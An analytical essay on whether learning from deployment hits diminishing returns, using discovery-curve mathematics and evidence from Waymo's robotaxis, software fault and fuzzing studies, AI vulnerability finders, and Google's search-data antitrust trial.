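# Rare events and diminishing returns in learning from deployment

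## What the claim says, and when it is true

Robotaxis, household robots, search engines and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) produce records while doing their real jobs, and their makers improve them partly by using those records. Deployment experience is what a system and its makers observe during that work. People count it in miles, hours, queries or tasks, depending on the machine.

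Robotaxis are a well-documented example. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. By Waymo's own comparison, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These cars have largely mastered ordinary traffic. They are also gaining experience quickly. Nine months earlier the total was 127 million miles, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

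Every car in such a fleet can benefit from what any one car encounters. Waymo (2023) described its software updates as working "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an automated critic examines the millions of miles the cars drive each week and picks out poor driving, which frees engineers to work on the hardest cases.

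The fleet has already met the common situations many thousands of times. The rest form the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of what happens. A rare kind of situation that the system may handle wrongly is called an edge case. In March 2026 the fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, an edge case that occurs once in a million miles comes up about four times a week, and one that occurs once in a billion miles about once in five years. The claim is therefore that learning from deployment slows down, because each further stretch of experience reveals fewer unfamiliar situations that matter.

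In 2018 the safety researcher Philip Koopman warned, in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, that a heavy tail of surprises could keep a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing from ever reaching acceptable safety. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argued that most driving data contain almost no information about dangerous events, so the amount of data needed grows dramatically as the events get rarer. They also wrote that self-driving cars were still much less safe than human drivers, which no longer fits Waymo's crash figures. But their argument about rarity still holds, because a fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still learn very slowly about the remaining dangers.

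The answer matters for takeoff, a period in which AI capability grows very fast, partly because AI helps to improve AI. Deployment seems like a natural source of such growth, because a better machine gets more work, which produces more data, which makes the machine better again. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much each additional period of experience improves the machine, and a little mathematics is enough to work out most of the possibilities.

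### A model of discovery

Suppose a fleet encounters distinct kinds of problems, such as a mattress on the road, a loose horse at a junction, or a traffic light lying on the back of a truck, and that kind i occurs at random at an average rate of pᵢ per mile. After n miles, the chance that the fleet has not met kind i is e^(−pᵢn), where e is about 2.718. For a problem that occurs on average once per million miles, that chance is 37% after one million miles and 0.7% after five million.

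Adding up the chances that the fleet has met each kind gives the expected number of distinct kinds met so far:

D(n) = Σ (1 − e^(−pᵢn))

Plotted against experience, D(n) is the discovery curve. It climbs steeply at first and then bends over. Its slope at any point is

M(n) = Σ pᵢ e^(−pᵢn)

and this is the missing mass, the rate at which situations of a kind not yet met still occur. Each term is the rate of one kind multiplied by the chance that the fleet has yet to meet it. A common kind contributes little because the fleet has almost certainly met it, and a very rare kind contributes little because it hardly ever happens. Most of the missing mass therefore comes from kinds with rates near 1/n.

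Mathematicians use the same formulas in the occupancy problem to study how many boxes contain a ball when balls fall at random into boxes of unequal size. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) collects the main results, and most of what follows relies on them. The link to machine learning comes from *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021), which considers a learner that only memorizes. It answers correctly on any kind it has seen before and fails on all others, so its error rate is exactly the missing mass.

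For a real machine, the quantity of interest is the residual failure rate, which is how often the system still fails. This equals the missing mass, the total probability of the kinds of event not yet seen, only if every kind causes a failure the first time it occurs and the makers then fix it permanently.

### Estimating the rate of surprises

The rates pᵢ are unknown, especially for events that have not happened yet, but we can still estimate the missing mass from a log of past events. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds of event that appear exactly once in the log, divided by the total number of events in the log.

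If a fleet has recorded 200 edge-case events, and 40 of them are of kinds that appear only once, then about 20% of coming events will be of new kinds. An event picked at random from the log has a 20% chance of being of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 199, and the next event on the road is in nearly the same position relative to the full log. If the 200 events took 10 million miles to collect, the fleet is encountering about four new kinds per million miles.

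This matches the formulas, in which the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in n miles, Σ pᵢn e^(−pᵢn), is n times the missing mass. According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), the estimate also converges on the true value as the log grows for long tails that fall off roughly as a power of the rank. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) proposed using the estimate to measure the risk that remains when a long run of automated tests has found no error.

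The estimate gives the current rate of surprises, but it cannot by itself forecast how quickly that rate will fall. That depends on how the rates of the rarer kinds are distributed, and the phrase "diminishing returns" is ambiguous on this point.

### Three meanings of "diminishing"

The claim might mean that the fleet finds fewer new kinds of event per mile as it drives more. This is always true. Every term in the missing mass shrinks as n grows, so the discovery curve flattens whatever the shape of the tail. But this is not very informative, because nobody plans to keep a successful fleet at a constant size. The fleet will learn less from the second hundred million miles than from the first, but if it has grown, it may drive them in a fraction of the time.

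When a fleet is growing, it is more natural to count new kinds per doubling of experience, D(2n) − D(n). This means comparing the number of new kinds found between 100 and 200 million miles with the number found between 200 and 400 million. The count can fall, stay level or rise from one doubling to the next.

Another measure is the ratio of M(2n) to M(n), the fraction of the missing mass that remains when n doubles. A fleet eliminates surprises fairly quickly if half remains after each doubling, but hardly improves if 90% remains. This ratio is the quantity that matters to passengers and to forecasters of how capable these machines will be.

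From one doubling of miles to the next, the number of new kinds of event a fleet discovers can rise while the gain from discovering them falls. Kinds that first appear at around n miles mostly have rates of about 1/n per mile, so those discovered in one doubling are typically half as frequent as those discovered in the previous one. If a fleet finds 1.4 times as many new kinds as in the previous doubling, but each happens half as often, their combined effect is only 0.7 times as large.

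### Four tails

The simplest case is a finite set of equally likely kinds, such as 1,000 kinds that each occur once per million miles. The fleet meets about 233 new kinds between one and two million miles, about 117 between two and four million, about 18 between four and eight million, and almost none after that. Earlier, the number rises with each doubling, from about 172 between a quarter and half a million miles to about 239 between half a million and one million, because most kinds are still unmet. Once the fleet has met most of the kinds, every further 2.3 million miles cuts the missing mass tenfold.

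Next, suppose the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Then as many kinds occur between once in one million and once in two million miles as between once in two million and once in four million, and so on. Each time the fleet's experience doubles, it therefore meets the same number of new kinds. Each batch is half as frequent as the one before, and the missing mass halves.

A power law has a heavier tail. The i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i^β, where β is the tail exponent, and a β nearer 1 means a heavier tail. After n miles, the fleet has met roughly the kinds with rates above 1/n. If the i-th kind has rate c/i^β, those are the kinds with i below (cn)^(1/β). The discovery curve D(n) therefore grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/β), and its slope, the missing mass, falls roughly in proportion to n^(1/β − 1). Doubling the miles multiplies the number of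 kinds discovered by 2^(1/β) and the missing mass by 2^(1/β − 1). Cutting the missing mass tenfold takes 10^(β/(β−1)) times as many miles.

| Shape of the tail | New kinds per doubling, compared with the previous doubling | Missing mass left after a doubling | Experience needed to cut the missing mass tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite set of equally likely kinds | Fewer, once the fleet has met about half of them | A smaller share each time, toward zero | A fixed number of extra miles |
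| Rates spread evenly on a log scale | The same number | 50% | 10 times as much |
| Power law, β = 2 | 1.41 times as many | 71% | 100 times as much |
| Power law, β = 1.25 | 1.74 times as many | 87% | 100,000 times as much |

In the last three rows, a fleet with Waymo's 271 million miles would have to drive a total of 2.7 billion, 27 billion or 27 trillion miles to make surprises ten times rarer. These totals differ only because each row assumes a different tail shape.

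An invented example shows how the power laws would look from inside a company. Suppose a fleet has met 1,000 kinds of edge case in its first 100 million miles. With β = 2, the next three doublings of mileage bring 414, 586 and 828 new kinds. Engineers have more new kinds to handle with each doubling, even though the missing mass falls from 5 new kinds per million miles to about 1.8 over the three doublings. With β = 1.25, the same doublings bring 741, 1,290 and 2,247 new kinds, and the missing mass falls only from 8 to 5.3.

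The claim that "each doubling surfaces fewer new edge cases" is literally true only for thin tails, where the undiscovered kinds are running out. If there are infinitely many kinds, the number of new ones per doubling can fall for a time but cannot shrink permanently to zero, as Gnedin and colleagues point out. With a heavy tail, new kinds keep appearing in growing numbers, but each matters less. A company that reports more new edge cases every year has therefore not shown that its machines are still learning fast, because a heavy tail produces the same pattern and is where learning is slowest.

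The claim can still be literally true if "matter" is defined by frequency. Suppose that a situation matters only if it occurs more often than, say, once in a billion miles. If edge cases of all kinds together have a finite rate, only finitely many kinds can exceed that threshold, even when the full tail is infinite. A fleet that drives many billions of miles will encounter them all. It is less clear that frequency alone should decide what matters. The missing mass measures how often surprises happen and ignores how bad they are, and a kind that occurs once in two billion miles may kill someone.

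There is no general answer to which tail real machines face, and the evidence from neighbouring fields is mixed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) notes that automated test runs stop making progress after a few hours on some programs but continue to make progress for days on others. In machine learning, error tends to fall as a power of the amount of training data, and Hutter observes that the measured powers for large neural networks are below 1/2. In the memorizing model, that corresponds to a β below 2, which is a heavy tail. But Hutter also calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, so this is only weak evidence that real machines face a heavy tail.

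Heavy tails can also end. Hutter looked at the frequencies of words in a book, where more than half of the distinct words appear only once. If each distinct word is treated as a kind of situation, the missing mass follows a power law quite well for a while and then drops faster, because the book contains a limited number of distinct words. Driving might be similar. A fleet's data would show a heavy tail as long as its experience was short compared with the gap between occurrences of the rarest kinds of situation, and there would be little warning that the tail was about to end.

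A maker with a good log can at least estimate β over the range covered so far. In a power law, the share of all known kinds that have appeared exactly once settles at 1/β, so β is about 2 if half of the kinds in the log have a single entry and about 1.25 if 80% do. Chance has little effect on the discovery curve. In the invented example with β = 2, it would typically move the count of 1,000 kinds by only about 20. Deciding what counts as one kind is harder. A loose horse and a loose cow could be two kinds or one, and a log that splits kinds finely will have more single entries, which makes the tail look heavier.

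### What the model takes for granted

All of this assumes that the rates pᵢ stay the same while the fleet learns, so the missing mass can only go down. Real fleets move into new cities, drive in winter for the first time and meet vehicles that did not exist when they started. Any of these changes can suddenly increase the missing mass. Böhme makes a similar complaint about software testing, where statisticians commonly simplify the mathematics by assuming that the source of events does not change.

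It also assumes that someone notices each failure. Software testers call this the oracle problem, because a statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of error that the tester's tools can recognize. If a car cuts off a cyclist and nobody records it, that kind of event is missing from the log, and the Good-Turing estimate will be too low. Waymo built its automated critic to address a related risk, that the driving software would be "grading its own homework" without one.

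Hutter's learner gets each kind of example right after seeing it once, but neural networks generally need more examples. Liu and Feng give a reason. Training a network means averaging, over many examples, the change that each example would make to the network's parameters. When only one example in a million bears on a dangerous event, the rest contribute noise and no signal. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the average is then at least a million times what it would be if training ignored the irrelevant examples, provided that the size of the individual changes does not depend on whether an example is relevant. They add that the network needs to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as from crashes. A fleet could therefore log an edge case, retrain on all its data and still get the case wrong the next time.

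The assumption I would expect to carry the most weight is that there is no transfer between kinds.

In the model, meeting a loose horse teaches the fleet nothing about a loose cow. Hutter acknowledges that most machine learning aims to generalize from one case to similar ones. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts his memorizer with learners that infer the hidden rules behind their data. Those learners improve little until they have enough examples to infer a rule. Their error then drops steeply because one rule covers many cases, which makes the learning curve S-shaped. A machine does worse than the model predicts when the world changes, failures go unnoticed or fixes don't work. Learning from similar cases makes it do better than predicted, possibly much better, because a system that has the right rule can handle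 a situation correctly the first time it meets it.

People who doubt that rare events must slow progress make three arguments. First, makers can collect targeted data by searching for, recording or staging chosen rare situations instead of waiting for them. Second, they can generate experience artificially, mainly in closed-loop simulation, where other road users react to what the tested system does. Waymo says it relies on such simulation because it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road". Third, they can aim for generalization, meaning correct behaviour in situations absent from the training data. The number of failures would then no longer depend on how many kinds of situation the machine has never met.

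## Software faults: from IBM mainframes to AI bug-finders

Software companies have been learning from use for longer than the makers of robots or self-driving cars. When a customer's program fails, a programmer traces the failure to a fault (a mistake in the code) and sends out a correction. Faults also fit the discovery model better than traffic does, because each fault turns up at its own rate and a good correction removes it from every copy of the program.

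In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM studied the bug history of the company's mainframe operating systems. IBM had corrections for faults that most customers had never run into, and Adams wanted to know whether customers should install them in advance or wait for trouble. Installing early is worthwhile only if the fault would otherwise cause problems often enough.

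Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, summarizes data showing that about 2% of the faults caused most of the observed failures, while a third of all faults failed so rarely that in practice they never failed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, report that in some large systems about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

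A customer who ran one machine day and night for ten years would have a 0.2% chance of encountering any particular fault of that kind. But if customers run, say, 5,000 machines in total, each such fault occurs on one of them about once a year, so the manufacturer learns of many faults that almost no individual customer will ever see.

Correcting the frequent 2% therefore brought most of the benefit. Correcting the rarest third gave a customer almost no benefit and could even do harm, because about one correction in seven was itself faulty, a figure Hatton also takes from Adams. Suppose a correction removes a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years but has a one-in-seven chance of introducing a new fault. On average the customer is worse off if the new fault causes a failure more often than about once in 700 years. That is quite likely, since nobody has used the new code long enough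 to expose its frequent faults.

A thousand rare faults, each causing a failure once in 5,000 years, would together cause one every five years. But the number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how it will behave. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a commercial system with many hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then gave almost no trouble in operation. Fenton and Neil guess that those modules had simply been tested more thoroughly, but they had no record of testing effort to check this.

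### Why large programs improve slowly

As a large system is tested and used, its failure rate falls much more slowly than it would if every fault had the same rate p. With equal rates, it would fall exponentially, in proportion to e^(−pt), where t is the amount of testing or use so far. According to Brady, Anderson and Ball in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, the chance that the t-th test fails is about k/t, where k is a constant for the program. They credit Adams with the first measurement of this pattern.

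With k = 50, a program fails about once every 20 hours after 1,000 hours of running, once every 200 hours after 10,000 hours, and once every 2,000 hours after 100,000 hours.

Each fault still has an exponentially shrinking chance of survival. The slow decline comes from adding up faults with very different rates. If the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that there are (k/p)dp faults with rates between p and p + dp, the failure rate is

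E(t) = ∫ (k/p) · p · e^(−pt) dp = k/t

Each doubling of t reveals k times the natural logarithm of 2 new faults, or about 35 when k = 50.

Brady and colleagues argue that large programs end up with this pattern under quite general conditions. They use the mathematics of thermodynamics, with 1/t in place of temperature, but part of the argument doesn't depend on physics. If each failure leads to the removal of one fault, the number of faults found so far equals the failure rate added up over all the testing to date. Because the failure rate only falls, this total is at least t times the present rate, so the present rate is at most the number of faults found divided by t.

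That gives an upper limit. The claim that the failure rate also stays close to k/t, instead of dropping well below it, is less certain. It depends on treating terms that change slowly with t as constants, and it would not hold for a program with only a few faults or with faults that have similar failure rates.

Brady and colleagues also report that Adams's measurements agree with their formula over several orders of magnitude in the fault rate. They get this agreement by interpreting the values in his tables differently than he did, as the number of faults at each rate multiplied by that rate. Even then, the fit is good only for the rarer faults. Among the more frequent ones, the number falls off as p^(−1.5), which corresponds to a power law with β = 2. Earlier debugging may have distorted this part of the data by removing many of the most frequent faults.

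Some programs improve more slowly than the k/t law predicts. Littlewood and Strigini give test data for a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total running time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Under the k/t law, both would have grown by the same factor. The number of failures and the improvement in reliability both fit a power law with β slightly above 2, so this system had a heavy tail, at least over the range that the test covered. This is one program, and the reliability figures come from one statistical model, but Littlewood and Strigini say they have seen diminishing returns consistently in their own work.

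### The most that N faults can do

Bishop and Bloomfield independently reached a similar result in *A Conservative Theory for Long-Term Reliability-Growth Prediction* (1996). Their bound holds for any distribution of fault rates, and its derivation takes only a few lines.

A fault with rate p is still in the program after use t with probability e^(−pt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore

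p · e^(−pt)

To find the worst case, differentiate with respect to p. The result, (1 − pt)e^(−pt), is zero when p = 1/t. The most troublesome fault is thus one that strikes on average once in the time the program has already run, and it contributes (1/t)e^(−1), or 1/(e·t). If the program started with N faults, the total cannot exceed N times this amount:

E(t) ≤ N/(e·t)

A program that started with 100 faults and has run for 10,000 hours should therefore fail, on average, no more than once every 270 hours or so.

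The bound is usually pessimistic. The failure rate reaches it only if all N faults have a rate of exactly 1/t, which can be true at only one moment in the program's life. If the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from once an hour to once in ten billion hours, N is about 23k, and the bound is about 8.5 times the actual failure rate of k/t.

For learning from deployment, the important part of the bound is N, the number of faults. If N is finite and corrections are reliable, the upper limit on the failure rate falls in proportion to 1/t, so makers are sure to make progress eventually. The bound doesn't apply to a power law with an endless supply of new kinds of fault, because N is then not finite. Brady and colleagues suggest that the number of lines of code limits the number of faults in a program, but nobody can set a comparable limit on the number of unusual situations in a city's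 streets.

Faulty corrections weaken the guarantee. A fault introduced by a correction has no history of use, so t starts again at zero for that fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad correction can do, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a correction is to run the program for a long time without seeing the correction cause a failure. A maker that updates its software every few weeks keeps adding new code, for which its past record is a poor guide.

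### How long a test has to last

Very low failure rates are also hard to demonstrate. Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this isn't excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

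NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such rates in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system with a target failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000. A reliable estimate would require far more than one failure.

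They then asked whether testers could save time by extrapolating from a program's improvement as programmers removed its bugs. In one of six programs from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take 45,000 to 680,000 years. For a hypothetical system that received one input a minute and that testers could run a thousand times faster than real time, it would still take 19 to 66 years.

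Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical testing, which means running a program and counting its failures, cannot establish such low failure rates. The program may well be that reliable, but its makers cannot show it this way. Deployment helps most when the target failure rate is higher. If 10,000 copies run around the clock and each fails on average once in a million hours, the first failure should come after about four days.

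### Fuzzing and the cost of the next bug

Software makers can look for faults without waiting for customers to run into them. One method is fuzzing, in which a machine feeds a program huge numbers of randomly generated or altered inputs and checks for crashes. By 2020, Google had been fuzzing continuously for over three years on more than 25,000 machines, and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. A fuzzer can test inputs as fast as its owner can pay for, so it is a good test of whether running enough inputs will uncover rare faults.

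In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They counted vulnerabilities and crashes, and measured in several ways how much of each program's code the inputs exercised. Adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same things. With 512 times as many machines, a job that took 5 hours and 40 minutes would take less than a minute. But each doubling of the number of machines added only roughly the same number of new finds, so a tester who wanted a steady supply of new bugs in a fixed time would have to keep doubling the machines.

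On 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability, a straight line in the logarithm of the number of machines accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in how many additional vulnerabilities the fuzzer found. On a larger set of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software, such a line accounted for more than 98% of the variation in crashes and in code coverage.

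Individual programs were less regular. Of six programs that the researchers tested separately, three yielded fewer new test inputs with each successive doubling. For the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. Coverage of libxml2, a library for reading structured text files, unexpectedly sped up. Böhme and Falk continued that test for three months and found two phases, each following its own straight line, so a forecast based on the first would have missed the second.

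Böhme and Falk simulated the larger groups of machines. They recorded when each discovery occurred in ordinary runs and divided the times by two, four, eight and so on, so their eight-minute test on 32 machines is the first 256 minutes of a run at normal speed. They measured the effect of more testing time and assumed that extra machines would be equivalent, with no delay in sharing results. In practice, extra machines would probably do worse. In a small trial with real parallel runs, 32 fuzzers that did not share their discoveries did not scale much better than 32 simpler fuzzers that learned nothing from earlier inputs.

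OSS-Fuzz projects often supply starting inputs built up from earlier work. With these inputs, discovery often nearly stopped soon after a test began, so the researchers removed them from the 263 programs. Their straight line therefore describes a search that starts almost from nothing. Code that has been fuzzed for years may yield much less per doubling.

The k/t law predicts a constant number of finds per doubling, so this experiment and Adams's mainframe records point to roughly the same kind of tail. Böhme and Falk reproduced their results in a simulation with 1,000 kinds of find. They call the simulation's distribution of rates a power law, but they drew the rates evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives a milder tail than the power laws in the discovery model.

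When they asked practitioners what the results meant, the practitioners mostly talked about better fuzzers. The security researcher Cornelius Aschermann objected that a bug's difficulty is not fixed, and that a better way of generating inputs can cut the effort needed to reach it by orders of magnitude. In the discovery model, this means the rates pᵢ can change when the search method changes.

### AI systems search the same code

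Since 2025, AI systems have tested Aschermann's point on a much larger scale. One early example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data that OSS-Fuzz had been testing for years. In autumn 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that a list of suspected problems from a researcher using AI tools had led to about 50 corrections. Most of the bugs were minor.

The AI company Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. Some were decades old, and some were in projects on which fuzzers had run for millions of hours of processor time. In March, Mozilla said that two weeks of work with the same model had uncovered 22 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, 14 of them high-severity. Firefox had already been through many years of fuzzing and expert review. According to Mozilla, some of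 the model's less serious finds overlapped with what fuzzers usually catch, but others were logic errors of kinds that fuzzers had missed.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without exposing the problem. Later that month, Mozilla said a new version of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the same model had found.

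Returns from fuzzing had diminished in many of these programs, but a different method found more faults. A fuzzer finds a fault only when one of its inputs happens to trigger it, so it can easily miss rare ones. A model that can work out what the code does may easily find a fault that random inputs rarely trigger. A flat discovery curve, or a low Good-Turing estimate of the rate of surprises, therefore indicates what the current method is likely to find next, not how many faults are left. Brady and colleagues had noticed the same thing with human testers. After one team reached the point of diminishing returns, a new tester would quickly find several important bugs.

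AI search may also have diminishing returns. Mozilla's two counts, 22 and then 271, suggest that a better model can find many more faults in code that an earlier model has already searched, but Mozilla may also have put more work into the second search. The counts don't show how quickly one model would run out of new faults to find in one program. Not every AI-generated report is useful, either. In January 2026, Stenberg ended curl's cash rewards for bug reports after a flood of worthless submissions, many written with AI.

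The newly found faults also differ from those that mattered to IBM's customers. A flaw that has gone unnoticed for 27 years causes almost no trouble in ordinary use, and Adams's figures suggest that removing it would barely change the failure rate most users experience. But an attacker can look for it and trigger it on purpose, so finding even the rarest faults can be very valuable for security.

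How far this carries over to robotaxis and robots depends on whether the unknown situations are already in the recorded data. A program's faults are in its code from the start, so a better reader can find them without waiting for a failure. AI agents that search driving data can likewise find problems that a fleet recorded but nobody noticed, but they can't find situations that no car has yet met.

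## Web search: what user data adds on rare queries

A search engine, like a robotaxi fleet, encounters unfamiliar situations only as they arise, in this case when somebody types a query that nobody has typed before. Google handles far more queries than any rival, so its experience should show whether the extra queries still help once a system has mastered the common cases. The US government and Google argued over this in court, and the evidence included Google's own measurements.

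The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) ruled in August that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google paid Apple, Mozilla and phone makers to make it the default search engine, and the government argued that these deals denied rivals the user data they needed to improve. Google replied that its closest competitor, Microsoft's Bing, already had so much data that more would make little difference.

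### From clicks to rankings

Suppose many people search for "currency conversion". The engine records which links they click, how long they hover over a result, and how quickly they come back to the list. A quick return suggests that the page disappointed the user. Google's Navboost system keeps a table of such records, with counts for each pair of query and web page, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). When somebody types the same query again, pages that earlier users chose can move up in the results.

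Click counts need some correction because people tend to click whatever is at the top. An early Google signal compared how often users saw a link with how often they clicked it. This would have kept the top link on top even if the second was better, so an engineer developed a version that corrected for position. Google combines the click records with many other signals, such as page quality.

A search engine has no clicks to learn from when a query is new, and a single click is weak evidence of which page suits most people. Suppose that page A suits 60% of the people who type a query, page B suits the other 40%, and each person clicks the page that suits them. The chance that B has more clicks than A is 40% after one click, about 13% after 20 clicks, and about 2% after 100. Another 100 clicks can hardly improve on that.

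Douglas Oard, a specialist in search systems at the University of Maryland, made the same point when he testified for the government. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023), he said that an engine soon has all the data it needs on a query as common as "Madonna", but "if I'm seeing zero or 20, there's a big difference". Some queries come up only once or twice a month on Google. An engine with 5% of Google's data would see one about once a year at most, so its engineers would have nothing to work on.

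### How much more Google sees

Google receives nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the government, compared 3.7 million distinct query phrases on Google and Bing. The District Court accepted his finding that 93% of the phrases appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing, leaving about 2% on both. On mobile devices, 98.4% were only on Google and 1% only on Bing. *Google’s Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, a repost of the plaintiffs' filing, defines rare "tail" phrases as those Google had received one to four times. Bing had never received 99.8% of them.

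Much of this follows from arithmetic. If one log is 20 times as large as another and the users are alike, a phrase that appears twice in the large log should appear 0.1 times on average in the small one, so the small engine will usually miss it. The shares also count exact phrases. Bing may never have seen a particular wording of a question about a broken dishwasher but may have answered the same question many times in other words. Whinston's figures therefore measure how much more Google sees, but not how much better its results are.

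Google trained Navboost on 18 months of user data until 2017 and has used 13 months since then. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data as Google collects in 13 months. The cut from 18 to 13 months suggests that the oldest data added little, though cost or privacy may also have been reasons. Nayak, a vice president of search at Google, testified that each additional piece of data is worth less and costs more to process, so there is a "sweet spot" at which to stop. The District Court agreed that user data has diminishing returns, but found it far from clear where they begin.

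Oard distinguished diminishing returns from vanishing ones, since gains that shrink with each extra billion queries may stay steady with each doubling. He also said that the gains follow different curves for common queries, rare queries, and queries about a single city or courthouse, because each type has a different amount of data.

### The experiment that cut Google's data

Google's expert, the computer scientist Edward Fox, tested the value of having more user data. In 2022, Google froze a copy of its search engine and retrained six of its ranking components on roughly a twentieth of its user data, an estimate of how much Bing had. It then ran a sample of mobile queries through both versions, and human raters scored the results on a scale from 0 to 100.

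*Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023) reproduces the figures. The retrained version scored 0.113 points lower, with a margin of error of 0.117, while Bing scored 3.924 points below Google in Google's own measurements. Fox concluded that the difference in user data explained only 2.9% of the gap. Even at the top of the margin of error, it would explain about 6%. A twentyfold cut is a little more than four halvings, so each halving of the data lowered the score by less than 0.03 points on average.

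For comparison, Nayak testified that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would cost about half a point.

Oard had three main objections. First, Google had retrained only some of the components that use clicks. It had left out, for instance, those that correct spelling and those that decide which pages to store. Second, the gap with Bing was probably smaller than 3.9 points, partly because Google tunes its engine to the raters' scores and Bing does not. Third, a frozen engine can't show how user data helps Google keep up with the news or helps engineers think of improvements. Oard claimed only that user data could explain the whole gap, not that it did.

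Fox also found a much bigger loss on rare (tail) queries than on the rest in a larger set of 15,000 queries, half of them from the tail. The exact figures are secret, but the 0.113 average gives a rough idea of how large the tail loss could be. Tail queries made up a quarter of the sample behind that average, so if the other queries lost nothing, the tail queries lost about 0.45 points each on average, nearly as much as from removing Wikipedia.

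Judge Amit Mehta called the experiment interesting but gave it little weight. He reasoned that if Google could do as well with Bing's amount of data, it would have followed up the result and stopped paying to store so much. Instead, it ran no further tests, and key employees had never heard of the experiment. He added that even if Bing had passed the point of diminishing returns, it had taken decades and a deal for Yahoo's data to get there, which left little hope for smaller engines. He also noted that Google had designed the retrained components using more data than any rival had ever had.

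The last of these reasons is the most convincing. The experiment measures how much data helps a finished system, not how much it helped while engineers were working out how to build one. The argument from Google's behaviour is weaker, since a company with Google's revenue might well keep data for a very small gain. Fox's result still seems informative about a mature search engine. For an average query, a twentyfold difference in experience had very little effect on the components he tested.

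Other evidence from the trial suggests that data isn't decisive. The District Court found that Bing had nearly caught up with Google on desktop computers, although it credited this partly to the queries Bing gets as the default on Microsoft's browser. Under cross-examination, Oard agreed that Google had overtaken AltaVista, then the leading engine, with less user data and a better way of ranking pages (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). But he noted that engines did not use clicks until about 2005, so the example may not apply to later engines.

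Economists have found mixed results on how search quality rises with data. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker, in *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), found little evidence that results became less accurate when search engines kept their logs for less time. Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi, in *Complementarities in Learning from Data* (2023), studied logs from Yahoo and found that results for a query improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when the engine had more data on each searcher. Both findings can be true, because old logs may add little to the average search even if the first few searches for a new phrase improve its results a lot.

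### Why new queries keep coming

Google has said for years that it has never seen about 15% of the searches it receives each day before. This share is the missing mass, counted per query, so it would fall as Google's log grew if people drew on a fixed set of phrases.

If the log grew eightfold, a 15% share would drop to about 5% for a power law with β = 2, about 10% with β = 1.25, and just under 14% with β = 1.05. The share therefore stays nearly constant over several doublings only if the tail is extremely heavy, with β close to 1.

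Another possible explanation is that the stock of phrases isn't fixed. People search for new products, new songs and the names of people who were unknown last week, which could keep the share of new queries steady whatever the shape of the tail. Google's counting method could matter too. If Google compared each day's queries with only the past year or so, the log would grow only with traffic once it covered that period. A round figure of 15% isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and probably more than one is true.

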